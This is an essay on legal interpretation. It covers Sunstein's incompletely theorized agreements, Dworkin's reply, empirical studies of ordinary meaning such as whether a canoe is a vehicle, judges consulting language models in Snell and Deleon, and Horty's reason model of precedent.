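This is an incompletely theorized agreement, like the one about the soldier's brooch. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argued that the law of a divided society depends on such agreements. When people cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular and go no deeper than the case requires. Sunstein acknowledges an older root of the idea in his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, where he quotes John Stuart Mill's observation that people who differ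 in their "ultimate standard" often agree on secondary ends.

### Phrases and results

People can also agree on an abstract phrase and disagree about what it covers. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Constitutions contain many such phrases, including "freedom of speech" and "equal protection of the laws". Their drafters could sign the same document because they left the disputed applications to others, usually courts.

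Sunstein is more interested in agreement on a result, or on a modest rule, among people who disagree about the reasons for it. For example, three supporters of the Endangered Species Act can all vote to protect the snail darter for different reasons. One may believe that every species has value in itself, another may want to preserve plants that could yield medicines, and a third may think God entrusted the natural world to human care.

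Some members of the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal judges in the 1980s wanted punishments to match what offenders deserved, while others wanted to deter crime. According to Stephen Breyer, a member who later joined the Supreme Court, they could not settle the dispute. Instead, they studied about 10,000 past cases and started from the sentences that judges had typically imposed.

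People sometimes agree on a principle without agreeing on why it is right or how to apply it. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about a UNESCO meeting in the 1940s, where somebody was astonished that bitter ideological opponents had accepted the same list of human rights. The opponents replied that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". They had not agreed on how to apply the list either.

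### A tracker on a Jeep

In 2005, police investigating Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, attached a GPS tracker to his Jeep. Their warrant had expired the day before. The device recorded the Jeep's movements for 28 days, and the evidence helped convict Jones of drug trafficking. The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution, adopted in 1791, forbids unreasonable searches. The government argued that following a car on public roads is not a search, because anyone may watch a car go by.

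In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices of the Supreme Court ruled for Jones, but for two different reasons. Scalia, writing for five, relied on property. The police had physically intruded on Jones's vehicle to get information, which would have counted as a search in 1791. Alito, writing for the other four, thought the intrusion was trivial and relied instead on the month of surveillance, because people reasonably expect that the police will not record their every trip for four weeks.

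Alito also mocked the idea of looking for an eighteenth-century equivalent. He wrote that a constable hiding in a coach to track its owner would have required "a gigantic coach, a very tiny constable, or both". His more serious objection was that Scalia's reason would not protect a driver whose car came with a tracker installed, since the police could follow its signal without touching anything. Scalia replied that such cases would need a different test and saw "no reason for rushing forward" to decide them.

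Justice Sotomayor agreed with much of what Alito said about privacy, but she joined Scalia's opinion because the physical intrusion was enough to decide the case and was the narrower ground. Her approach is close to what Sunstein recommends.

### Why leave the reasons out

The main argument for such agreements is that people with opposed moral and religious views have to live under the same law. If a court had to settle what privacy is for before deciding about the tracker, it might never decide, or it might have to declare one side's view of life wrong. Sunstein thinks that focusing on particulars helps keep society stable and lets people who disagree show one another respect.

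The respect matters most to those who lose. Suppose a religious group loses a case because it missed a statutory deadline. It would lose much more, and could expect to lose again, if the court said instead that religious reasons deserve no weight in public life.

Judges also have little time and limited ability. A trial judge with hundreds of cases cannot work out a theory of justice for each, and most judges would do it badly if they tried. Hercules, the ideal judge Dworkin imagined, has no such limits and does not have to convince colleagues.

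Finally, a shallow ruling is easier for later judges to build on. Sunstein wrote that silence about a contentious matter can "allow the present to learn from the future". When the Supreme Court ruled in 1971 against the company that refused to hire mothers of young children, it did not give a full theory of equality between the sexes. Such a theory would probably have reflected what nine men thought about women at the time, and later courts would have had to work around it when they considered sexual harassment.

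Leaving out a theory can also make change harder. If a court gave only a narrow reason for a ruling, people who want to extend the ruling have less to appeal to, and their opponents can say that the court decided nothing else.

### Dworkin's reply

Dworkin answered in "In Praise of Theory", a lecture published in 1997 that placed Sunstein and the judge Richard Posner in a "Chicago School" of anti-theoretical jurisprudence. He accepted that judges rarely need philosophy in ordinary cases. But every legal claim assumes some principle, and an opponent may show that it conflicts with others the law accepts. The judge then has to look for a more general principle to resolve the conflict. Dworkin called this "justificatory ascent", and nobody can say in advance how far a judge will have to go. Cardozo made such an ascent in *MacPherson* when he moved from asking whether a Buick was more like a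 carriage or a coffee urn to asking when manufacturers owe a duty to strangers.

One of Dworkin's examples is a woman injured by a drug that many companies had sold, who cannot find out whose pills she took. Earlier cases required a victim to show who had caused the injury, which suggests that she should lose. But in those cases the defendant might have had nothing to do with the harm, whereas all these companies sold the dangerous drug. The California Supreme Court had faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where it voted four to three to allow such claims against the makers in proportion to their market shares. Dworkin wrote that "analogy without theory is blind". Like Alexander, he thought that comparing cases could not settle the woman's claim, because somebody first has to explain why the law requires proof of who caused an injury.

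An incompletely theorized agreement also requires at least two people. Judges who have already reached the same conclusion don't need to argue about why, but this is little help to a judge who is still undecided.

Sunstein thinks judges should use more theory when they cannot decide a case otherwise, or when long experience with a subject has made a general principle convincing. He also counts low-level principles as reasons, so a judge who avoids grand theory can still have reasons for a decision.

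Dworkin is right that a contested case requires a reason, but the reason need not extend to first principles. In the drug case, a judge could say that companies which exposed the public to a danger should share its cost when nobody can trace the pills to their maker. People who think accident law should be fair and people who think it should reduce the cost of accidents could both accept that. They would have to argue about those underlying aims only if a case arose in which the two supported different outcomes.

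### The sixth case

A doctor and a lawyer sit on a hospital committee that approves research. The doctor wants to forbid research that may hurt people, and the lawyer wants to forbid research on people who have not agreed to it. They have voted the same way in five cases, so they have never discussed this difference.

| Proposed research | Could it hurt people? | Did they agree to it? | Doctor | Lawyer |
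|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secretly infecting patients with hepatitis | Yes | No | Forbid | Forbid |
| 2. Slipping an untested drug into patients' medicine | Yes | No | Forbid | Forbid |
| 3. Performing experimental surgery that patients think is routine | Yes | No | Forbid | Forbid |
| 4. Asking volunteers how well they sleep | No | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| 5. Testing volunteers' saliva | No | Yes | Allow | Allow |
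| 6. Studying leftover blood, with names removed, without asking the patients | No | No | Allow | Forbid |

They disagree about the sixth case, although neither has changed her mind or made a mistake. In the first five cases, the research was either dangerous and done without consent, or safe and done with it. The doctor's rule and the lawyer's rule give the same answer in all such cases, so no number of them could show which rule the committee was following. The rules give different answers about the leftover blood because that research is safe but done without consent. The doctor and the lawyer would also disagree, with their positions reversed, about volunteers who knowingly agree to let researchers infect them with malaria.

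Two yes-or-no features give four possible combinations, of which the committee had seen only two, and ten features give 1,024. Any list of past decisions will cover only a fraction of these, and an unforeseen case may have a feature that was not among the ten. If the doctor and the lawyer had explained their votes, they could have predicted the split, but their disagreement over reasons would also have started earlier.

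The justices in *Jones* agreed on the outcome for different reasons, and those reasons supported different outcomes in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained phone company records, without a warrant, that showed where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been over 127 days. They had not touched any of his property. Under Scalia's reasoning about physical intrusion there was no search, while Alito's reasoning about long surveillance suggested that there was. The Court held five to four that the police had carried out a search.

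The votes did not follow the earlier reasons neatly. Eight of the justices from *Jones* were still on the Court. The four who had joined Scalia's opinion split two to two, and Alito himself dissented. He thought ordering a company to hand over its own records was different from spying on someone. So even people who share a reason can disagree when a case has a new feature, because the reason has open texture too.

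In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed an incompletely theorized agreement on AI policy between researchers worried about near-term harms and those worried about long-term ones. They warned that the agreement might be brittle. Caputo has since applied Sunstein's account of such agreements to AI systems that people guide with collections of cases.

### What silence can protect

An agreement can last for a long time and still be unjust. The delegates who drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 disagreed about slavery, and they avoided the word. They wrote instead of "other Persons" and of a "Person held to Service or Labour", and one clause required the return of such people if they escaped to another state. Delegates who hated slavery and delegates who owned slaves could both sign this. The enslaved people had no part in the agreement, and it helped keep them enslaved.

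The sentencing commission had a milder form of the problem. Using past sentences as a starting point let its members avoid an argument about justice, but it also carried over whatever was unjust in those sentences. The commission did change some of them, such as those for white-collar criminals, which it thought had been too lenient.

Sunstein concedes that agreement does not make a result just, and that people should sometimes challenge a shallow consensus with a deeper principle. But he points out that ambitious judicial theories can also be unjust. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court tried to settle the national dispute over slavery by ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. A narrower decision would have done less harm. This is a good reason for judges to be cautious, but it does not justify an agreement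 to the people it leaves out. The case for mutual respect assumes that everyone whose interests are at stake has a say in the agreement.

### Whether people agree more about cases

Much of this depends on the factual claim that people who disagree about principles will often agree about cases. Well-known evidence comes from the commission that Congress created in 1974 to propose rules for medical research, after newspapers revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis. Its eleven members included doctors, lawyers and scholars of religion. Albert Jonsen, a member, and Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the commission, recalled in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that the members mostly agreed about particular kinds of research but disagreed about the reasons.

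This is testimony from two participants who were defending case-by-case reasoning, not a measurement. The commission later published three general principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Its members could therefore agree on abstract phrases as well as on particular cases, and had trouble mainly with the reasons connecting the two.

In a study published in 2007, Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked several thousand people online about a runaway train that would kill five people. More than four in five thought it permissible for a passenger to turn the train onto a side track where it would kill one person, but only about one in ten thought it permissible for a bystander to stop the train by pushing a man in front of it. The pattern was similar across ages, religions and levels of education. Most of those who judged the two cases differently could not give a reason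 that explained the difference. This supports Sunstein's claim that people can agree without a shared theory, though many participants seem to have had no theory at all.

An older survey, published in 1960, found the reverse. James Prothro and Charles Grigg questioned 244 registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. At least 94 per cent accepted each of several general principles of democracy, such as the right of minorities to try to win over the majority. But only 63 per cent would have let someone give a speech in their city against churches and religion, and only 44 per cent a speech in favour of communism.

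The two studies do not really conflict, because the choice of questions largely determined what each could find. Prothro and Grigg compared principles that hardly anyone would reject with cases they expected to be divisive. A survey on banning cars from a park and on the ultimate basis of property rights would probably find much more agreement about the cars than about the property rights. Neither study used a random sample of the cases people have to decide, so neither can show how often agreement on old cases would carry over to a new one.

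## Whether people share a meaning at the edges

Textualists assume that most readers of a statute would agree on what its words cover. Fuller assumed that people cannot apply a rule without thinking about what it is for. Both are claims about how ordinary people think, and courts rely heavily on the first. According to *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, a search in May 2021 found the phrase "ordinary meaning" in about 223,000 American cases. Psychologists and lawyers have begun to test both claims with experiments.

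### New shoes and muddy feet

Suppose John wants to keep his apartment clean and hangs a "no shoes" sign on the door. One friend tries on a brand-new pair inside, which leaves no dirt. Another walks through mud barefoot and then comes in. The first friend violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and the second does the reverse.

Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida used this rule in one of four experiments they published in 2020. They also used Hart's ban on vehicles, Fuller's ban on sleeping in a station and a ban on cellphones in class. They asked 200 volunteers whether people in various stories had broken the rules. They estimated that a participant had a 62 per cent chance of finding a violation when someone broke only a rule's wording, and a 22 per cent chance when someone defeated only its purpose. The volunteers with legal training, about half the group,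 followed the same pattern.

Purpose still mattered, since many participants excused people who had clearly violated a rule's wording. In another experiment, 272 people considered a restaurant that had banned dogs after one annoyed the customers. Nearly all thought a misbehaving dog broke the rule, even when it wore a realistic pig costume, and only 7 per cent thought a goldfish did. Forty-eight per cent thought a guide dog broke the rule.

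In both experiments, participants also answered separate questions about the words and the purpose. The researchers suspected that these extra questions had affected the results, so they tested 364 more people, who rated violations from 1 to 7. Without a question about whether the person in the story was morally to blame, breaking only the words and defeating only the purpose both scored about 3.5. With that question, the score for breaking only the words rose to about 4.6, while the score for defeating only the purpose hardly changed.

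The researchers think that people's spontaneous idea of a rule includes both its words and its moral aim. On this view, someone who has already said that John's friend did nothing blameworthy can then consider the rule separately, by its words alone. But the researchers accept that the results also fit another explanation. People may think a rule consists only of its words, yet hesitate to say that a blameless person broke it until they have had a chance to call her blameless. Fuller was partly right about what people mean by a rule if the first explanation is correct, whereas on the second he noticed a common mistake in applying one.

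The wording was clear in all these cases, so they resemble Fuller's sleeping passenger more than Waismann's gigantic cat. The researchers also wrote 24 borderline cases and showed them to 175 people. In one, Congress responds to a fatal accident by forbidding drivers to send text messages, and a man called Felipe then crashes while dictating a message to his phone. Separate groups rated whether he had broken the law, whether he had sent a text message while driving, and whether he deserved blame. Across the 24 cases, judgments that someone had broken a rule correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (0.61) as with judgments that the rule's wording applied (0.55).

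This result is consistent with Hart's view that judges should consider a rule's aims when its words are unclear. However, each participant in this experiment answered only one kind of question, and the test with 364 people showed that leaving out the question about blame can give purpose more weight. The unclear wording may therefore have made less difference than it seems.

### Why groups settle on the words

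Most of these volunteers were Brazilian. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) extended the research to 15 countries, with 5,794 participants across all its studies. People generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, but the size of this difference varied markedly between countries because moral judgments influenced some populations more than others. Legal experts were more likely than laypeople to set their moral judgments aside.

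The researchers also tested whether the need to coordinate could explain this preference. They had pairs of people play a game that rewarded them for coordinating their answers without communicating, which made them keep more closely to the literal meaning. Two people may disagree about whether a rule's purpose is good, or how far it extends, but each can see the literal meaning and expect the other to see it too. This is a practical argument for textualism that does not depend on how Congress works.

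Following a law's plain meaning may also make judges less partial. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, tested 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners and found that sympathy for one side affected their decisions, but less when Katz told them to follow the plain meaning than when he told them to consider what the legislature intended. This supports Schauer, who defends textualism by pointing to the mistakes judges make when they have more freedom.

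A rule's words can only coordinate people who read them the same way. A driver and a park keeper who have never met will both expect a "No vehicles" sign to exclude a car. But if half the population thinks a canoe is a vehicle and half does not, neither the driver nor the keeper can use the word to predict whether the other would count a canoe.

### Is a canoe a vehicle?

People disagree about whether a canoe is a vehicle. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, recruited 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public, and asked some of each group whether 25 things were vehicles. The three groups gave very similar answers. Every judge who answered from ordinary understanding accepted buses, trucks and ambulances, but all three groups split roughly in half over a canoe. About 5 per cent of answers were obvious mistakes, such as denying that a car is a vehicle, which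 is too few to explain an even split.

Most people Tobia asked accepted bicycles and airplanes as vehicles, and most rejected roller skates and toy cars. Hart had treated all four as debatable, so ordinary speakers seem to agree about some of the cases he thought were unclear. However, Tobia asked only whether each thing was a vehicle, without mentioning a park. Someone who calls a bicycle a vehicle might still expect to be allowed to ride it in a park that bans vehicles.

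Tobia mainly wanted to test the tools judges use to find ordinary meaning. Some participants received only a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something". Others received sample sentences and a list of words that often appear near "vehicle", both taken from a corpus, a large searchable collection of texts. Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

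Nearly every judge with the dictionary definition classified canoes, bicycles and airplanes as ailacs, but almost none of those with the corpus evidence did. Only 68 per cent of the judges using the corpus classified a bus as one. Tobia then tested ten words, including "weapon", "food" and "furniture", on another 2,835 people. On average, someone who relied on either tool alone would have been wrong about 20 to 35 per cent of the time. For the hardest items, the error rate was 80 to 100 per cent.

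In a smaller experiment that helps explain why the two tools disagree, Tobia asked people how far each thing was a prototypical vehicle and how far it was technically a vehicle. The corpus results closely matched the ratings for "prototypical", and the dictionary results closely matched the ratings for "technically". Journalists mostly write "vehicle" when they mean a car, so a corpus contains few examples of canoes being called vehicles, but this does not show that people would refuse to call a canoe a vehicle. Tobia calls that inference the "Nonappearance Fallacy".

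People therefore have at least two standards for applying the same word, and it isn't obvious which one a statute uses. Sometimes the wording helps. Tobia suggests that a ban on "any and all vehicles" points to the broad standard, and a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" to the narrow one. Holmes used similar reasoning about the list in *McBoyle*. But when a statute contains only the noun, a judge cannot learn which standard to apply from more data about usage.

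The error rates probably overstate how often judges go wrong, because a judge who consults a dictionary also knows from ordinary English that people don't call a baby carrier a vehicle. *The Corpus and the Critics* (Lee and Mouritsen, 2021) defends corpus searches as a remedy for weaknesses in dictionaries and in judges' own intuitions. *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, Egbert and Lee, 2023) proposes that textualists sometimes add corpus searches and surveys to their traditional tools. A judge who does this can be more confident in her reading when the methods agree, and when they disagree she learns that the ordinary meaning is less plain than one dictionary made it seem.

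Canoes are older than the English language, so the split over them is evidence of vagueness, not open texture. It is relevant to open texture only indirectly. People still disagree about canoes after centuries of familiarity, so judges should not assume that people will agree about a delivery robot the first time they see one.

### Different ideas of a finch

An even split could mean that every person is unsure and half happen to answer yes, or that two groups have settled but different ideas. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that stable differences between people are common. In the study, 1,799 Americans each compared one animal or politician with others by answering 36 questions twice. A typical question was whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

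For a typical question, two people chosen at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. Participants repeated their own answers 88 per cent of the time, so random guessing does not explain the disagreement. The researchers then sorted people with similar answers into groups, using a statistical method that adds a group only when it explains the data better. They also applied a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. They concluded that a population has at least ten to thirty versions of even a common concept.

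In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether various adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the results showed a similar number of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Two birdwatchers could disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still identify every finch in the garden correctly, so these numbers do not mean that people have ten to thirty different meanings of "finch" in the sense that matters to a court. The differences may matter more when something new appears, because people often decide whether to extend a word by asking what the new thing resembles. Two people who have always applied "vehicle" to the same objects might discover that they had been relying on different resemblances, much as the doctor and the lawyer on the hospital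 committee discovered their different rules.

People also seem largely unaware of these differences. Marti and colleagues asked participants how many people out of 100 would give the same answer they did. Participants usually guessed about two-thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or well over half. They guessed higher only on the questions where people agreed most.

This may help explain why opposing justices can each find a statute clear, as they did in *Cargill*. The participants were not judges, and lawyers have professional reasons to sound certain. But Tobia found that judges understand ordinary words much as other people do, so judges may also overestimate how many readers share their understanding. If so, a judge's confidence that a text is plain is weak evidence that the text is plain.

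### The trampoline and the chatbot

Surveys take time and money, and some judges have wondered whether a language model could replace them. The idea attracted wide attention after an insurance dispute in Alabama. James Snell, a landscaper, had installed a trampoline at ground level in a family's backyard. He dug a pit, added a drain, built retaining walls and topped them with a wooden cap. He also planted shrubs and trees. A girl later fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued. Snell's insurance covered injuries arising from "landscaping", which the policy did not define, and the insurer refused to defend him.

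The trial court held that the everyday meaning of "landscaping" did not include installing a trampoline. On appeal in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Judge Branch (2024) found it unnecessary to decide what the word meant. Snell's insurance application had asked whether he built or put up recreational equipment, and he had ticked "No". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so he lost whether or not "landscaping" was ambiguous.

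Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain how he had approached the word. Dictionaries had not settled its meaning for him, so he tried ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Their answers suggested that the job was landscaping, as Insurance Journal's *Is Trampoline Job Landscape Work?* reports. In his opinion, which EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reproduces, Newsom proposed that courts should at least consider such evidence.

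Newsom mainly argued that developers train these models on a very wide range of writing, from novels to internet comments, so the models' answers should reflect how ordinary people use words. The models can also account for context, and they are cheap and easy for anyone to use. He acknowledged that they sometimes invent facts, that their training data includes little from people who seldom write online, and that lawyers might try many questions and report only the answers that help their side. He did not want judges to let a model decide a case.

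*Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) describes how Newsom returned to the subject in *United States v. Deleon*, later in 2024. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the court had to decide whether he had "physically restrained" her, which would increase his sentence. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The wording of the answers varied but their core meaning was the same, and he found the variation reassuring because a group of people would not all give identical answers either. Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* quotes him as writing that it would be "myopic to ignore" the models.

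Other judges have used models as evidence of what people know. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the highest court of the District of Columbia overturned a woman's conviction for leaving her dog in a hot car. A dissenting judge argued that the danger is common knowledge, and cited ChatGPT's answer that leaving a dog in a hot car is harmful.

Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo about the items on Tobia's list and compared its answers with those of the people Tobia had surveyed. They ran each question 100 times to see how the answers were distributed, not just which was most common. Some forms of the question produced poor matches. The best matches came from asking about beliefs and having the model reply on a rating scale.

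This is encouraging for Newsom's proposal, but Engel and McAdams needed the survey to find out which question worked. A judge with a new word has no survey to check the model's answers against, and would have little need for the model if she did.

Jonathan Choi reached more negative conclusions in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He found that models' answers to legal questions depended heavily on the phrasing, the choice of model and how the researcher turned its output into a verdict. He also questioned the claim that models simply reflect ordinary usage. After a model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to give helpful and acceptable answers, and Choi found that this further training can move its judgments away from the patterns in the text.

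Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues likewise found in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) that changing the form of a question could lead models to a very different conclusion. The models' judgments correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

Developers have since released much stronger models, which may give more consistent answers, but consistency alone would not make those answers good evidence of what people mean by a word. A model that always classified a canoe as a vehicle would be consistent but would misrepresent half the population. When people disagree, an accurate model's answers have to reflect the disagreement, and a judge who asks only once for a yes or a no will not see it. The thirty answers Newsom collected in *Deleon* were an improvement on a single one, but thirty answers from three models are not equivalent to a sample of thirty people.

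The fairest comparison for models is with the tools judges already use, and Tobia's results show that dictionaries and corpora can also mislead. A textualist who relies on those tools has no strong reason to exclude models altogether. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) warns that model-generated definitions may influence how courts read insurance policies. It is also hard to use models to show what a phrase meant to readers in 1934, because most of their training text is recent.

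### What a judge can do with a divided public

Textualists can accept that ordinary meaning sometimes doesn't settle a case. If people disagree about whether a canoe is a vehicle, the textualists' usual default would leave canoes outside a criminal law about vehicles. But they still have to say how much agreement makes a meaning ordinary. Tobia calculated his error rates with thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent and did not choose between them. If 60 per cent of people call something a vehicle, a judge will apply the statute under the 50 per cent threshold but not under the other two, and no fact about English shows which threshold is right.

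Pojanowski (2026), in *Faces of Formalism*, distinguishes loyalty to the original sources of law from the use of a predictable method that constrains judges, and points out that one is possible without the other. A fixed threshold of 75 per cent would constrain judges, but Congress never enacted it.

Ordinary people may not expect the words of a statute to have their everyday meaning. According to *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, laypeople defer to legal experts on what legal words mean. The article uses this finding to defend *Bostock*, in which Gorsuch gave "because of" its legal sense. If people read statutes this way, textualists can still appeal to readers' understanding, but their argument about fair warning is weaker. A reader who assumes that "because of" means whatever lawyers think it means has not learned from the statute what it forbids.

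Purposivists have less trouble with the canoe, because they can ask whether canoes would disturb the park or endanger anyone in it. The experiments with shoes and dogs count against Fuller's claim that people never apply a rule without considering its purpose, but a purposivist can still argue that judges ought to consider it. Purpose was also unusually easy to apply in those experiments, because participants read why John had banned shoes, whereas the judge in *Getty* had to choose between several plausible purposes. People who disagree about what a word covers may also disagree about what a law is for.

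Hart's account fits the survey results best, since people agree almost completely about buses and disagree about canoes. Dworkin could reply that a vote on canoes does not show which reading of the law is best justified, and the surveys give no evidence against this. The differences that Marti and colleagues found are a bigger problem for judges who reason by analogy, because two careful people may notice different similarities, as Cardozo and Bartlett did with the Buick, and each expect everyone else to agree.

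## What a line of decisions settles

People who disagree about whether a canoe is a vehicle can let a court decide and follow its ruling. The ruling settles the matter for canoes and almost certainly for kayaks, but perhaps not for paddleboards. How far it extends depends on how earlier decisions limit later courts, which lawyers find hard to explain even though they work with precedents every day.

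### Rules that later courts can rewrite

The simplest explanation is that a court lays down a rule and later courts must apply it. Alexander thinks precedent should work this way, with each rule staying in force until a court with the necessary authority overrules it. But in Levi's history of the law on dangerous products, judges kept changing the rule as they applied it, and many legal theorists accept that a court may do this when it distinguishes an earlier case. The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson called this a paradox. Rules are supposed to keep decisions consistent, and it is hard to see how they can if they change from case to case.

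Horty (2025) illustrates the problem in *The Logic of Precedent* with two parents, Jack and Jo, who treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. She asks to stay up and watch television, and Jo lets her because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. Max has done his chores but has not finished his dinner or done his homework. Jack refuses because of the homework. Max protests that under Jo's ruling any child aged nine or over can stay up. Jack answers that the rule does not apply to children who have not done their homework.

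If Jack could add any exception he liked, Jo's ruling would not limit him at all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on Simpson's work, argued that a later court may change an earlier rule only by adding a further requirement, which narrows it. The narrowed rule must still produce the same result in the case that introduced the original rule and in every later case that relied on it.

Jack's exception meets both conditions because it only narrows Jo's rule and still lets Emma stay up. He could not have replaced the rule with one that lets girls stay up, because that would include a seven-year-old girl, whom Jo's rule excluded. He also could not have limited the rule to children who finish their dinner, because Emma had not finished hers.

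The conditions explain how Jack can be free in some ways and limited in others, but they look arbitrary. He presumably changes the rule to improve it, and a change that breaks the conditions might improve it more. Horty's solution is to treat Jack as bound by Jo's judgment about which reasons are more important, rather than by the rule.

### Ranking the reasons

Horty developed this account from a proposal by Grant Lamond and calls it the reason model. Mullins (2026) sets out the definitions in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. The model represents every dispute as a set of factors, each favouring one side. A precedent consists of the factors that were present (*X*), the outcome (*s*), and the reason the court gave for that outcome (*R*). *R* must consist of factors in *X* that favour *s*.

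A court that decides for *s* because of *R* has treated *R* as more important than everything on the other side. If *V* is a set of factors favouring *s* and *U* is a set favouring the opposite outcome, the precedent ranks *V* above *U* when *V* includes all of *R* and every factor in *U* was present in the facts of the case, *X*. *V* may contain more than *R* because an additional reason for *s* cannot weaken that side, and *U* may contain fewer factors than the losing side had because removing a reason cannot strengthen it.

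A body of precedents combines the rankings from all its cases. The combined ranking is inconsistent if it puts some *V* above some *U* and also *U* above *V*. A later court may reach any decision, for any reason present in its case, as long as adding that decision keeps the combined ranking consistent. If only one outcome passes this test, the precedents require that outcome.

Jo's decision treated being at least nine as more important than an unfinished dinner, so Jack could not have refused Max because of his dinner. But Emma had done her homework, so Jo never had to weigh age against unfinished homework, and Jack could treat the homework as more important. Horty proves that this test and Raz's conditions always allow the same decisions. This makes the conditions less arbitrary than they look, because a court that meets them respects the priorities earlier courts set.

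### A moped, a scooter and an ambulance

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) applies the model to Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. In its example, a court has kept out a moped because it can go fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though its owner rides it for recreation. Later courts have to decide about a motorised scooter and an ambulance. The table adds to this example that the moped was also noisy, to show why it matters which reason the court gave.

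| Vehicle | Reasons to keep it out | Reasons to let it in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moped | Dangerous speed, noise | Recreation | The court keeps it out because of its speed |
| Electric scooter | Dangerous speed | Recreation | The court must keep it out |
| Ambulance | Dangerous speed | Emergency use | The court may decide either way |

The scooter is dangerously fast, and the only reason to let it in is recreation. The moped decision ranked dangerous speed above recreation, so the court has to keep the scooter out, even though the scooter is silent.

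The scooter's case would come out differently under a simpler view, which Mullins calls the result model. On that view, a precedent consists only of its facts and its outcome, and it controls a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The case against a silent scooter is weaker than the case against a noisy moped, so the court could let the scooter in. The first court settled more than the outcome of its own case by saying that speed alone was enough to keep the moped out.

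No court has yet ranked emergency use against speed, so a court can let the ambulance in or keep it out without contradicting the moped decision. Its choice will rank the two, and that ranking will bind later courts. If the court lets the ambulance in because of its emergency use, a later court must also admit a fire engine that is just as fast and has no other disadvantage. But if the fire engine would also crush the flower beds, the later court can keep it out for that reason.

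In the reason model, a court can avoid following a precedent that otherwise applies only by relying on a factor that was absent from the earlier case and that favours the side that lost it. Spikes on the scooter's wheels would be new, but they would give the court no reason to let it in. An unforeseen feature that does favour the losing side always frees the court from the precedent, because no earlier decision can have ranked it. The model does not determine how the court should then decide.

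Heydari and Leowald argue that open texture shrinks as precedents accumulate, because the ranking covers more situations. This is true as long as the list of factors stays the same, but an unforeseen situation may add a new one. A century of rulings on speed, noise and recreation in a park would still include none on whether a delivery robot may film the people it passes.

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) offers another way to see how much a set of precedents leaves open. It compares the precedents with a classifier, a function that assigns every possible combination of factors to one side, to the other or to neither. Adding a factor that favours the winner, or removing one that favours the loser, must not turn the win into a loss. The paper proves that precedents are consistent exactly when at least one such function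 agrees with all of them. Usually many do. After the moped decision, for example, one function that fits would admit every ambulance and another would exclude them all.

### Where the factors come from

Horty thinks people reason this way outside court too, including when they use words with open texture. As Heydari and Leowald describe his account, earlier uses of "vehicle" have ranked the reasons for and against applying the word, and this ranking makes a new use required, forbidden or merely permitted. For example, the precedents forbid applying the word to a child's tricycle, which is slow and gives no reason for a ban. The word's open texture remains only in the merely permitted uses. They say this account does not need Hart's settled core.

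This makes Hart's idea of relevant resemblance more exact by specifying which resemblances count and how courts have weighed them in earlier decisions. But the ambulance example illustrates the development of the park rule better than that of the word "vehicle". An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, as the judges in Tobia's survey agreed. Emergency use is a good reason to let it into the park, but not to deny that it is a vehicle.

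The model also requires people to decide beforehand which features of a case count as factors and which side each one favours. Mullins notes that it fixes both the facts of a precedent and the court's reason in advance, so it cannot represent disputes about either. With a delivery robot, one person may treat the lack of a driver as a reason for exclusion, because there is no one to brake, while another treats it as a reason for admission, because it rules out drunk driving. Until they settle this, the model cannot be used to determine whether any precedent applies.

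The outcome of the bedtime example depends on the same choice, even though the facts don't change. If the parents count undone homework as a reason against staying up, Jack may refuse Max. If they instead count finished homework as a reason in favour and undone homework as neutral, Jack has to let Max stay up. Max lacks one of Emma's advantages, but Jo did not rely on it, and the only reason left for refusing him is his dinner, which Jo ranked below age.

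Mullins shows that the absence of a fact sometimes counts as a reason for the opposite outcome, but not always. An airline seems to have a reason to refuse an animal that is not on a leash or in a cage. But in a trade secrets dispute, bribing a rival's employee weakens a company's case, and not having bribed anyone doesn't strengthen it.

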